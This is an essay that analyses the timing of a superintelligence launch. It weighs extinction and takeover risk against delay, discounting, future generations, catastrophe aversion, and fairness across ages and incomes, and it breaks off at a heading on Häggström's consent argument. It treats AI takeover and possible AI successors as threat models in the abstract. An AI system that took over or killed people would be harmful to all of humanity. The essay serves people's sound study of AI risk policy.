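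The package includes up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade, about 3% of its listed costs. Spending that much would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by just 1 in 65,000. It is much more plausible that $10 billion of safety research could do this than that 15% of GDP would be well spent, because the first researchers can work on the most promising problems.

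### Accepting a risk and paying to reduce it

Jones finds in one paper that a risk above 25% can be worth taking, and in another he recommends spending very large sums to reduce a risk of 1%. Both can hold because the papers address different questions, which he calls complementary: how much risk to accept for a benefit, and how much to pay to make the risk smaller.

Suppose AI would halve mortality and bring 10% growth. Jones's planner with a curvature of 2 would accept an extinction risk of up to 29%, and so would build AI if the actual risk were 10%. But at $10 million a life, cutting the risk from 10% to 9% is worth $100,000 to each American, or $33 trillion for 330 million people. The planner should therefore be willing both to build AI and to spend trillions of dollars making it safer.

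Larger benefits from AI strengthen both the case for building it and the case for making it safer. Let U0 be the value of a future without AI and U1 the value of a future in which AI succeeds. Building AI is worthwhile if the risk is below 1 − U0/U1, and each percentage point of risk that safety work removes is worth 1% of U1. In Jones's second model, halving mortality increases U1 by about a third. This raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29% and makes each percentage point of risk reduction worth about a third more.

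So the more people expect from AI, the more reason they have to make sacrifices for safety. Thinking a 10% risk is worth taking is no reason to leave it at 10% if a cheap test or a short pause could bring it down to 8%.

Safety spending can also change whether AI is worth building. The same planner would refuse to build it at a risk of 35%. If safety work could lower the risk to 20%, building AI would make the future about 13% more valuable than never building it, before subtracting the cost of the work.

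## How does the answer change if future generations count?

Bostrom's 2026 models count only people alive today. If future generations count equally, the best delay before launching superintelligence usually grows from months or years to decades. The delay is still finite, because something else could end humanity in the meantime.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own. It contains about 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10^23 people could live there at once, and more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settlement was delayed. If people were instead simulated on computers, he estimated the loss at about 10^29 lives per second.

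These numbers seem to call for haste. But Bostrom pointed out that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. A delay loses a thin slice of the future, and extinction loses all of it. If the future would last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk is worth 1% of that, so people should accept a delay of up to 10 million years to remove it. The number of people per star makes no difference, because it multiplies both losses equally. (Many writers now use "astronomical waste" for what extinction would lose. As the forum reference entry *Astronomical waste* explains, the phrase originally meant the cost of delay.)

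The 10 million year figure assumes that humanity lasts that long once it gets past AI. If humanity still faced a 0.1% chance of extinction each year after the launch, it could expect only about 1,000 more years, and removing a percentage point of AI risk would be worth a ten-year delay. The philosopher David Thorstad similarly argues that high background risk makes reducing any one danger less valuable. *Summary high risk low reward*, a forum summary of his argument, adds that reducing a danger would still be overwhelmingly valuable if life improves quickly and people can eliminate most of the risks.

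Discounting reduces the weight of the future even more. At 3% a year, the entire future counts as only about 33 years, so removing a percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of four months.

### When should people stop waiting?

Even someone who cares only about humanity's survival has a reason not to delay AI too long, since a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill everyone before it is launched. Binder's 2021 model, which Bostrom describes as minimalist, weighs this danger against the falling risk from AI. In the model, a successful launch makes humanity permanently safe, a failed one kills everyone, and the only goal is to reach safety.

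Let h be the yearly chance that something other than AI kills everyone, and p(t) the AI risk after t years. If people launch after t years, humanity's chance of reaching safety is

e^(−ht) × (1 − p(t))

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch succeeds. Waiting helps as long as the chance of success grows by a larger percentage each year than h. If safety work lowers the AI risk at a constant rate r, that means

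r × p > h × (1 − p)

The rule that counts future generations is almost the same as the rule for people now alive, but it uses the yearly risk of extinction in place of the death rate. The death rate is far higher than that risk, so the two rules can give very different dates.

For example, if the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, people should wait until the AI risk falls to h / (h + r), or 0.94%. Another year of safety work would then raise the chance of success by about 0.1%, which just offsets that year's background risk. If the AI risk starts at 20%, the wait is 29 years. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, Bostrom's model for people now alive gives a wait of 8.1 months, or about 8.4 years with more realistic death rates.

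The next table compares the two rules, using Bostrom's 2.5% death rate for people alive now and a 0.1% background risk of human extinction.

| Safety progress per year | Risk now 20%: best for people now alive | Risk now 20%: best for humanity's survival | Risk now 50%: best for people now alive | Risk now 50%: best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | At once | At once | At once | 3 months |
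| 1% | At once | 79 years | At once | 170 years |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 29 years | 9.4 years | 38 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7.1 years | 3.9 years | 8.4 years |

Counting future generations changes the answer most when safety work reduces the risk slowly but steadily. If the risk falls by 1% a year, nearly everyone now alive would die before it had fallen much, but humanity as a whole has time to wait. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting achieves too little even for humanity as a whole.

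In the 29-year case, the delay raises humanity's chance of reaching safety from 80% to 96%. With realistic death rates, about a third of the people now alive would die before the launch.

Binder's model also sets an upper limit on the delay, however well safety work goes. If the AI risk is 20%, launching today gives humanity an 80% chance of survival. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving the wait drops below 80% after 223 years, so even a perfectly safe launch after that would be worse than a launch today. If people never launch and the background risk never falls, extinction is eventually certain.

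A government might launch earlier than humanity should, even if it uses the same rule. If it thinks there is a 1% chance each year that a rival will destroy it, it has reason to use 1% in the rule instead of 0.1%. It would then launch after 8 years, at an AI risk of 8.7%.

AI systems already in use can add to the danger of waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the hazard of running existing models from the hazard of building stronger ones. During a pause in development, people face only the first. If existing models raised the background risk from 0.1% to 1% a year, the best delay for humanity would fall from 29 years to 8. Safety research might also reduce the hazard from existing models, which would make a longer delay worthwhile again.

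Gan emphasises that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, developing at full speed carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. If the developer first devotes all its computing power to safety research and accepts at most a year's delay, the risk falls to 8%, even if the research is somewhat less productive than those judgments imply. If safety work kept reducing the risk at that rate, by almost 90% a year, the two rules would differ by less than a year and a half.

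### What else could kill everyone during the delay?

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) compares the risk that delaying superintelligence removes with the risk that it adds. He guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Using estimates from Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, he puts the combined risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar ongoing risks at about 0.003% a year. A year's delay would therefore remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and even a 1,000-year delay would add only about 3%.

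New technologies other than AI also pose a large risk. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for dangers nobody has foreseen and 1 in 50 for other risks that people create. Together these are about 8%, close to his 10% for AI. McAleese notes that an aligned superintelligence could help people through later technological transitions. If it came first, humanity might have to survive only the AI transition on its own, instead of all of them.

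McAleese concludes that faster AI development might reduce total risk if the other risks are larger than AI risk, or are growing. But comparing the totals isn't enough, because the answer depends on how much each risk would change during a delay. An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.09% a year, far below the one percentage point a year by which he expects safety research to reduce AI risk. On his figures, people should wait the full 50 years until the AI risk is gone, which would raise humanity's chance of surviving from 50% to about 96%.

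He says his guess about safety research only needs to be right to within a factor of ten. That is accurate enough for the comparison with state risks, but not for the one with new technologies. If the AI risk fell by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, a delay would at first remove only about twice as much risk as it added. The dangers from new technologies may also arrive close together. If cheap home-made pathogens were likely within five years, a launch just before then could be safer than one ten years later.

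Governments could reduce this problem by slowing other dangerous technologies as well as AI, while speeding up protective ones such as vaccines. Bostrom calls this *differential technological development*. It would give safety researchers more time without making people face engineered pandemics first, though McAleese acknowledges that coordinating it may be hard.

### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

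Slowing technology down could also prolong a dangerous period. In an earlier version of the argument, Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", technologically advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but end this period sooner.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) analyzes this for dangers that depend on the level of technology. If the world passes through a dangerous level twice as fast, it spends half as long there and faces half the total risk. Staying at that level would eventually be fatal. With a 0.1% risk each year, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and less than a 1% chance of surviving 5,000. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning the world to its 1924 state might lower today's risk, but people would have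 to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

Growth also makes people more willing to pay for safety, for the same reason that Jones's planners become more cautious as they get richer. The yearly risk can therefore rise and then fall as the economy grows, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

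In one simulated world, the risk of extinction is now 0.1% a year and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Skipping ahead ten years raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points, which is small compared with the 16 points that humanity gains by waiting in the 29-year example.

The argument is weaker for a transition risk, such as the launch of superintelligence. If developing a technology twice as fast doubles the yearly danger, people face twice the danger for half as long, and the total risk stays the same. If it quadruples the yearly danger, perhaps because developers skip tests, the total risk doubles. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore find that faster growth could raise or lower this kind of risk.

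Their main result is also about speeding up all technology together, not AI alone. In one of their examples, safety measures keep improving at their original pace while other technology speeds up, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. Binder's model is similar in that a year of safety work lowers the AI risk by the same fraction however advanced AI is. But if researchers can make AI safer mainly by studying and using more capable systems, speeding up AI does less harm to safety. So the case for faster AI depends on whether safety research needs more time or better AI.

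Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that governments choose safety policies well, and they say that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the result. Shulman and Thornley argue that present policy is far from optimal. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast, but below that rate, people could get richer faster without becoming less safe.

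### Would earlier generations have gambled everything?

One reader of Bostrom's forum post asked what would have happened if earlier generations had considered only their own lifespans, as in his models. They might have bet humanity's survival on slim chances of immortality, and the species would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom's formula wouldn't have favoured every such bet. Imagine that medieval alchemists had offered everyone an untested elixir that would either kill them or extend their remaining lives from 40 years to 1,400. The formula would have favoured taking it only if the chance of success was above 2.9%, and the actual chance was practically zero. But the objection still applies to generations with a real chance of success. If ten generations in a row each accepted a 20% risk of extinction, humanity would have only an 11% chance of surviving.

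Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that if humanity had died out in the Middle Ages, we would never have existed, so we would have lost nothing. This reply is consistent, but it means that our existence gave medieval people no reason to refuse the bet.

Another version of the objection is about yearly risk. If people accept a 1% chance of extinction every year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99^100, or about 37%. But in Bostrom's and Binder's models, people take the risk of a launch only once. A launch with a 20% risk is about as dangerous as 22 years at 1% a year.

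In practice, though, developers repeat the gamble, because they keep building stronger models and each could bring new dangers. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed limiting the existential risk each leading company may create, with 1% a month as an example. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of catastrophe would be 42%.

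People might face another such gamble after a successful launch. Those who could expect to live for 1,400 years might later have a chance to live for 49,000, which is also 35 times as long. Under Bostrom's simplest formula, any risk below 97% would again be worth accepting.

### How much weight should distant generations get?

Häggström finds the focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work helped to establish *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should matter a great deal in present decisions. But Bostrom had already written in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian who counts all possible lives should always choose safety over speed, while one with a person-affecting view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe. His 2026 paper analyzes the second case in detail, but he doesn't seem to have published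 a matching analysis of the first yet.

Voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and not much to foreigners who are alive today. One defence of the person-affecting view is that most policy is therefore even narrower than the view itself. This helps predict what governments will do, but it is a poor argument about what they should do, because the same reasoning would let a government ignore the foreigners whom its AI might kill.

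The best delay can also change a lot even if governments value future people less than people now alive. The next table uses the case with 20% risk and 10% safety progress, and adds a value for humanity's survival to the years that people now alive can expect to live. It assumes a 2.5% death rate and a 0.1% background extinction risk.

| Value of humanity's survival | Best delay | AI risk at launch |
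|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the lives of people now alive | 8.1 months | 18.6% |
| As much as 1,400 years for everyone now alive | 6.6 years | 10% |
| Ten times that | 21 years | 2.2% |
| So much that nothing else matters | 29 years | 0.9% |

If humanity would otherwise last a billion years at its present size, someone who counts a future year of life as only about 1/70,000 of a present one should still want to wait 21 of the 29 years. If humanity's future were much shorter, the same person would have less reason to wait.

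### Would AI successors make up for human extinction?

Some utilitarians doubt that counting future lives favours delay at all. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nobody to build another civilisation, but AI systems that wiped out humanity could go on to settle the galaxy. If those systems were conscious and lived well, a utilitarian who cares equally about all welfare would have little reason to prefer human descendants. On this argument, the usual case for delay relies on an unstated preference for humans. Without that preference, the choice depends on the interests of people now alive, who may gain from faster AI if the risk is low.

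Defenders of delay can answer that AI systems might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things that have no value. Opponents reply that hardly anyone has argued for this in detail, and that an AI civilisation could just as well turn out better than ours.

But delay can be worthwhile even if AI successors would have considerable value. Suppose the expected value of a future run by them is half that of one run by people. A takeover would then lose half the future's value instead of all of it, and the best delay in the 20% case would fall only from 29 years to 22. Launching at once would be best only if the AI future were worth more than about 95% as much as the human one.

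Great uncertainty about what AI minds would be like doesn't make 95% a reasonable estimate. If people kept control, they could still create AI minds once they concluded that those minds would live well, whereas AI systems that had taken over might have no interest in creating good lives for anyone.

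## Is the death of everyone at once worse than as many separate deaths?

A 1% chance that all 8 billion people die has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 80 million, which is about as many as ordinary causes kill in 15 months. Bostrom's formulas treat the two as equally bad because they count only the expected share of people who die. Anyone who counts future generations will think the 1% chance of extinction is much worse. The remaining question is whether there is still a difference if only people now alive count.

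If 80 million of the world's 8 billion people will die and nobody knows who, each person has a 1% risk of death. Each person has the same risk if there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. Any difference in how bad the two cases are must therefore come from the pattern of the deaths.

### Fair risks and mass deaths

Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that sharing risks fairly conflicts with avoiding disasters that kill many people together. Suppose Ann is certain to die and Bob is safe. It seems fairer to give each of them an independent 50% risk. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is now a 25% chance that both die.

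Someone who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths, and still prefers the fairer arrangement, must think that an even chance of no deaths or two deaths is better than one certain death. This implies that the second death adds less harm than the first, so they can't consistently be averse to catastrophes, which would mean thinking that the second death adds more.

| Arrangement | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
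|---|---|---|---|
| Ann is certain to die, Bob is safe | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Each has an independent 50% risk | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| A coin toss decides which of them dies | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| A coin toss decides whether both die | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, as Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, they face equal risks but never die together. In one of the paper's examples, two people have independent risks of 50% and 25%, so both die with a probability of 12.5%. Evening out the risks to 37.5% each can raise the chance that both die to 37.5%, leave it at 12.5% or reduce it to zero, depending on how the risks are correlated.

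If a launch of superintelligence would kill either everyone or nobody, it is like the coin toss that decides whether both people die. Everyone faces the same risk. A lottery that killed exactly 80 million people would share the risk just as fairly, so Keeney's kind of fairness gives no reason to prefer one to the other. Someone averse to catastrophes would choose the lottery, because it could not kill everyone at once.

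### Is it better to share one fate?

Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, would choose a coin toss that decides whether Ann and Bob both live or both die over one that decides which of them dies. With the second toss, we know in advance that one of them will end up far worse off than the other, even though we don't know which. With the first, they fare equally whatever the result.

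For each possible outcome, he finds the equal level of welfare that would be just as good as the actual, unequal distribution, then averages these levels by probability. Suppose that living is worth 4 and dying 0, and that we allow for inequality by averaging the square roots of people's welfare and squaring the result. One survivor and one death then count as ((2 + 0) / 2)², or 1 each, although the plain average is 2. The shared gamble gives everyone 4 or everyone 0 with equal probability, so it counts as 2. With the same square roots, the certain death of 1% of humanity is about twice as bad as a 1% chance that everyone dies.

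Fleurbaey thinks that the wish to avoid catastrophes is attractive only because we worry about later generations. He concedes that it is less intuitive to prefer a hazard that kills everybody or nobody to one that strikes people independently. His approach also implies that how well people lived in the past can affect which risks people should take today, an awkward consequence that he discusses at length.

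Another reason to prefer a shared fate is more personal. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) recalls an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a family of four must fly and one of the four available planes is defective. Each of them has a one-in-four risk of dying whether they fly together or separately, but if they fly together, nobody is left to grieve. After the certain death of 80 million people, a survivor with 20 close relatives and friends would have an 18% chance of having lost at least one.

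The US president and vice president travel separately so that if one dies, the other can do the job. Having survivors matters for humanity too, but mostly because of what they would go on to do.

Surveys offer some support for the shared gamble. Of the 19 survey results that Rheinberger and Treich tabulate, 13 show people accepting a more catastrophic pattern of deaths when the expected toll is the same, three show them avoiding it and three are mixed. One of the exceptions is *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), which tested Keeney's question. Most respondents preferred the certain death of one unidentified person to small independent risks for everyone.

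However, people's answers depend heavily on the wording. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, 78% of people chose to gamble when the question described how many would die, while 72% chose the certain result when it described the same outcomes as lives saved. Most of the surveys also used scenarios with fewer than 1,000 people at risk, so they provide little evidence about extinction.

A very large disaster can do more harm per death than a small one, because it can wreck the society that the survivors depend on. Keeney measures how catastrophic a risk is by counting deaths, and Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* argues that this measure is plausible only if the count is read broadly enough to cover such effects. But these effects don't make extinction the worst case for people now alive, because extinction would leave nobody to suffer the aftermath, whereas a disaster that killed half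 of them would leave 4 billion survivors to live through it.

### Parfit's two wars

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he considered the difference between the two wars far greater, because the second would also end human history, which might otherwise have gone on for a very long time.

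Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Most people, he says, would see a greater difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. If only people now alive count, they are right. With 8 billion people, the first war kills 7.92 billion, and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit's comparison is a powerful argument for counting future generations, but it doesn't show that extinction is especially bad for people already alive.

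Still, people now alive may care about what happens after they are gone. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that many of our activities would lose much of their point if we knew that humanity would end soon after our own deaths. A cancer researcher or a composer, for example, might see less reason to keep working. On the person-affecting view, this is a reason to count extinction as somewhat worse than the same number of separate deaths, and how much worse depends on how strongly people care about what happens after them.

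### Would you kill 97% to extend the lives of 3%?

Bostrom mentions only in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also be read as the expected share of people killed. A reader of the forum version thought this footnote undermined much of the argument. If only the expected share matters, a 97% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 97% of people. Someone who would accept that chance in return for 1,400 years of life should then also accept killing 97% of humanity today so that the other 3% can live that long. The reader expected nearly everyone to find the second trade horrible.

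The reader then argued that Bostrom's gamble is even worse than this deal for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, since the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild. So anyone who rejects the deal should reject the gamble too. The reader added that choosing the survivors at random, or in whole groups of family and friends, wouldn't make the deal acceptable. The reader also applied the argument to a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Under Bostrom's timing formula, the best time to launch would be when the risk reaches 32%, and the matching deal would kill about a third of humanity.

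Bostrom denied that his model makes a 97% risk acceptable. He also replied that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. And a lottery that gives everyone the same chance still produces radically unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

The point about killing is fair, but "allowing technological progress" is too mild a description of launching a system that you think may well kill everyone. We can also remove the deliberate killing from the example by comparing a medicine that kills exactly 97 of every 100 people who take it with one that has a 97% chance of being a bad batch that kills everyone who takes it. Most people would surely refuse both, even though the doctors offering them don't want to kill anyone.

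Bostrom's point about inequality is stronger. If we apply Fleurbaey's method with square roots to years of life, the gamble counts as 3% of 1,400 years, or 42 years each. The deal, in which 97% of people are certain to die, counts as only (0.03)² × 1,400, or 1.3 years each. With no launch, people have 40 years. Someone who dislikes inequality can therefore consistently accept the gamble and reject the deal, as long as they care only about people now alive.

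The reader is right, though, that even a little concern for humanity's survival makes the 97% gamble a bad one. Suppose humanity would survive without a launch, and its survival is worth V extra years of life to each living person. The gamble is then worth 42 + 0.03V years and never launching is worth 40 + V years, so the gamble loses once V is above about two years. At a 20% risk, never launching is better only if V is above 5,400 years. The argument is therefore much stronger against launches near the 97% limit than against safer ones.

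The footnote's definition is harmless for adding up the life expectancies of people now alive, provided the survivors get the promised benefits. But it isn't suitable for judging humanity's chances of survival, because a 20% probability of catastrophe may include only a 10% risk of extinction.

### A launch can wait, but nobody can undo extinction

People who postpone a launch can still go ahead later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why this matters for decisions such as whether to clear an old forest. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but people who leave it standing can still clear it after they have learned more about its value. Leaving it standing therefore has an extra value, even for someone who isn't averse to risk.

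How much this matters for AI depends on what people can do with the information. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is safe and a 20% chance that it would kill everyone, and that a year of testing would show which. If people launch it immediately, they live another 1,120 years on average. If they test first and launch only if the system is safe, the average is about 1,101 years, using Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%. Waiting is slightly worse because some people die during the year, and the people saved by the test have only 40 years left. With the present death rate of 0.76%, the two choices are about equal.

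If developers could repair a deadly system in another five years, waiting would give people about 1,335 years. Waiting can also be worthwhile without repairs if people discount later years. At a 3% discount rate, the year of testing raises the value of their remaining lives from 26.0 discounted years to 29.1, because discounting makes the 40 years they keep count for more relative to later years.

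Bostrom's timing formula already includes part of the value of keeping options open. It counts the later launch as a benefit of delay and treats extinction as the loss of all remaining years, so adding a separate bonus for open options would count the same benefit twice. The formula leaves out learning, because it assumes people know from the start how fast the risk will fall. His model with safety tests includes some learning, since people launch or wait depending on the results. It still leaves out unplanned discoveries, such as a new way to control AI systems or a change of mind about what kind of future to aim for.

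Waiting also causes irreversible losses. People who die during a delay can't benefit from a later launch, and the delay might never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but balks at the cold water. On each planned launch date, people may think "not today". Even if nobody wavers like this, the people in charge may always be fairly young and healthy, with good personal reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but worries that it could happen under a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion.

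The more a delay adds to life expectancy, the higher the chance of it becoming permanent can be before it stops being worthwhile. With a 50% risk and 10% safety progress a year, the best delay in his model raises life expectancy from 700 years to 910. By our calculation, that delay would still be worthwhile with up to a 24% chance of becoming permanent. With a 20% risk, the best delay of 8.1 months adds only ten months of life, so by the same calculation a 1 in 1,300 chance would cancel the benefit.

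### Outcomes that are neither death nor success

A launch might also leave people alive under a permanent tyranny, or in lasting misery. Bostrom's formulas cannot represent a life worse than death. They can represent a tyranny in which life is still barely worth living, but, strangely, they could count it as an improvement on not launching. If each year under the tyranny were worth a tenth of an ordinary year, 1,400 of them would count as 140 years, three and a half times the 40 years people have without a launch.

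For a life worse than death, suppose a launch has an 85% chance of success, a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 5% chance of giving people 1,400 years of a very bad life. Let b be how bad each of those years is, compared with how good an ordinary year is. Launching is better than never launching if

0.85 × 1,400 − 0.05 × 1,400 × b > 40

The verdict reverses when b is above 16.4, which means that a person would refuse to spend a month in that life in return for 16.4 extra months of ordinary life. Anyone who would refuse this trade should also refuse the launch. Many people would probably accept the trade if that life were like a harsh prison, but not if it involved torture.

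The next table keeps the extinction risk at 10% and varies the chance of the bad life. Its last two columns show how bad each year must be for never launching to be the better choice.

| Chance of the bad life | Chance of success | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 86 | 33 |
| 5% | 85% | 16.4 | 5.8 |
| 10% | 80% | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 70% | 3.4 | 0.7 |

The length of the bad life matters as much as its severity. If it lasted 40 years instead of 1,400, each year would have to be 575 times as bad as an ordinary year is good to reverse the conclusion in the 5% case. If, without a launch, people had the same 5% chance of spending their remaining 40 years in such conditions, the reversal point would rise from 5.8 to 14.5 with 3% discounting but barely change without discounting.

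Bad outcomes also affect how long people should wait before launching AI. If each bad year is five times as bad as an ordinary year is good, one percentage point of risk of a bad outcome counts as much as six points of extinction risk. The 10% risk of extinction and the 5% risk of a bad outcome then count together as a 40% risk of extinction. At 10% safety progress a year, the best delay in Bostrom's first timing model is just over seven years. If the whole 15% were a risk of extinction, it would be best to launch at once.

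This assumes that safety work reduces both dangers equally. But research that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to a tyrant. If the chance of the bad life stayed at 5% however long people waited, the best delay would again be zero, because waiting would remove only the smaller part of the danger. For a delay to be worthwhile, people would also have to use it to limit who can control the AI.

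## Who bears the risk, and whose consent is needed?

Bostrom's models mostly treat humanity as one average person with 40 years left to live. But a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old face very different choices, and an AI launch would come on the same day for both. Bostrom accepts that no single date is best for everyone. Other things being equal, he thinks people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure.

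### Five years left, or 65

Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and a successful launch raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. Someone with 5 years left then gains life expectancy as long as the risk of dying from the launch is below 1 − 5/1,400, or 99.6%. For someone with 65 years left, the limit is 95.4%. The two limits are close because 1,400 years is so much more than either person has now. They differ much more if people discount later years, or if a successful launch brings only 20 extra years.

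| Highest acceptable risk | 5 years left | 40 years left | 65 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years after a launch | 99.6% | 97.1% | 95.4% |
| 1,400 years, 3% discounting | 87% | 44% | 32% |
| The same, with power 0.74 | 77% | 35% | 25% |
| 20 extra years, no discounting | 80% | 33% | 24% |

Even a 32% limit is too high for a typical young adult. It is based on a constant 1.5% chance of dying each year, about twenty times the actual figure for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. If the chance starts at 0.07% and rises by about 6% a year, the 20-year-old still has 65 years left on average, but very few people die early. With 3% discounting, the 20-year-old's limit is about 15%.

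They also disagree about timing. Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. Counting only years of life, the person with 5 years left should want the launch now, because waiting would help them only if the risk were above 65%. The 20-year-old should want to wait about 22 years, until the risk is below 2%. A launch today would give each of them an expected 1,120 years of life. Waiting 22 years would raise the 20-year-old's expectation to about 1,350 years and cut the older person's to about 20.

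### Do poor people gain more from hurrying?

Suppose two people each have 40 years left and discount the future at 3%. The comfortable one rates their life at 0.8 on the health economists' scale, the poor one rates theirs at 0.4, and a successful launch would raise both to 1. The comfortable person should accept a risk of up to 55%, and the poor person up to 78%.

This assumes that both would get the new medicine. Effective drug combinations for HIV reached patients in rich countries in 1996, but in 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking them. If the poor person had only a one-in-four chance of getting the treatment, their limit would fall to 47%, below the comfortable person's. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he sets aside the question of how benefits would be shared, even though his claim that the poor should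 want an earlier launch depends on it.

He also argues that poor people have fewer years left, and that the younger populations of poor countries narrow this gap with rich countries but don't close it. His own shortcut of subtracting the median age from life expectancy at birth suggests otherwise. Ethiopia's life expectancy is about 67 and its median age is about 19, which leaves 48 years. In Japan, the figures are about 85 and 49, which leaves 36. Ethiopia's yearly death rate is also only about half of Japan's, so a year's delay would lead to fewer deaths per head there.

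Within a rich country, poor people tend to die earlier than richer people. Across countries, though, the case for developing AI faster to help the poor rests mostly on how hard their lives are, and much less on how soon they will die.

### Extra weight for the worse off

*Prioritarianism* is the view that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom gives the example of a rich person who has run out of cash and needs a taxi home. A hundred dollars might help the rich person as much as it would help a poor person, but a prioritarian would still rather give it to the poor person. Diminishing marginal utility is a reason to favour the poor person only if the money would do them more good.

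He thinks prioritarians should want a faster launch than his main models suggest. People who are badly off have less to lose and more to gain from the gamble, and those who are old or ill can't wait for better odds.

He doesn't put numbers on this, but the timing example illustrates it. Suppose the world contained only people like the 20-year-old and people with 5 years left. An immediate launch would give more total expected years than a 22-year wait if at least 17% of people had 5 years left. If this group's years counted double, 9.5% would be enough.

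A 90-year-old has fewer years left than a 20-year-old but has already had many more, so it's unclear which of them is worse off. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens a person's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50. There is only one dose, and he thinks the 10-year-old's claim to it is no stronger.

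There is good reason to compare whole lifespans, and on that measure the old may not be worse off. Bostrom suggests that people in rich countries who are now around 80 will have the shortest lives, since younger people will benefit from decades of medical progress. But an American who has reached 80 can expect to live to about 89. To match that, a child born today would have to live ten years longer than the current US life expectancy at birth. That may well happen, but the difference is too uncertain to add much weight to either side.

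Prioritarians could also give extra weight to lives that turn out badly, rather than to people with poor prospects beforehand. If a launch killed everyone, children would have had the shortest lives. Anyone who thinks dying at five is especially bad therefore has a reason to be more cautious than the average suggests.

### Is seventy years enough?

Some bioethicists defend the "fair innings" view that doctors allocating care should give priority to people who would otherwise not reach a normal lifespan. Bostrom also considers a stronger view, which he calls the "full cup", that life beyond about seventy adds little value.

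Suppose that only the years before 70 count. Our 20-year-old can expect about 47 of the remaining 50 without a launch, and about 49 after a successful one. They should therefore refuse any risk above about 4%, unless the launch also makes life better. If it makes life twice as good, their limit is 52%. An 80-year-old has no years at stake either way. Bostrom agrees that anyone who accepts the full-cup view should favour significantly longer delays.

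He rejects the view because he thinks it confuses age with the pain, loneliness and lost abilities that often come with old age. People with youthful health, whose friends were also still alive, might value their eighth decade as much as their third. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest in excellent health. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

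This is good evidence against the full cup, which is a claim about how much a year is worth to the person living it. The evidence doesn't extend to the value of an eight-hundredth year. It also doesn't answer the fair innings view, which is about who should come first. Even if a 90-year-old would enjoy another decade as much as a 20-year-old would, it can still be unfair to provide that decade by gambling with the 20-year-old's chance of reaching 70. Bostrom notes that a fair innings would get longer if people normally lived to 500, but people have to decide about the launch while a normal life still lasts seventy or eighty years.

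### Häggström's demand for consent

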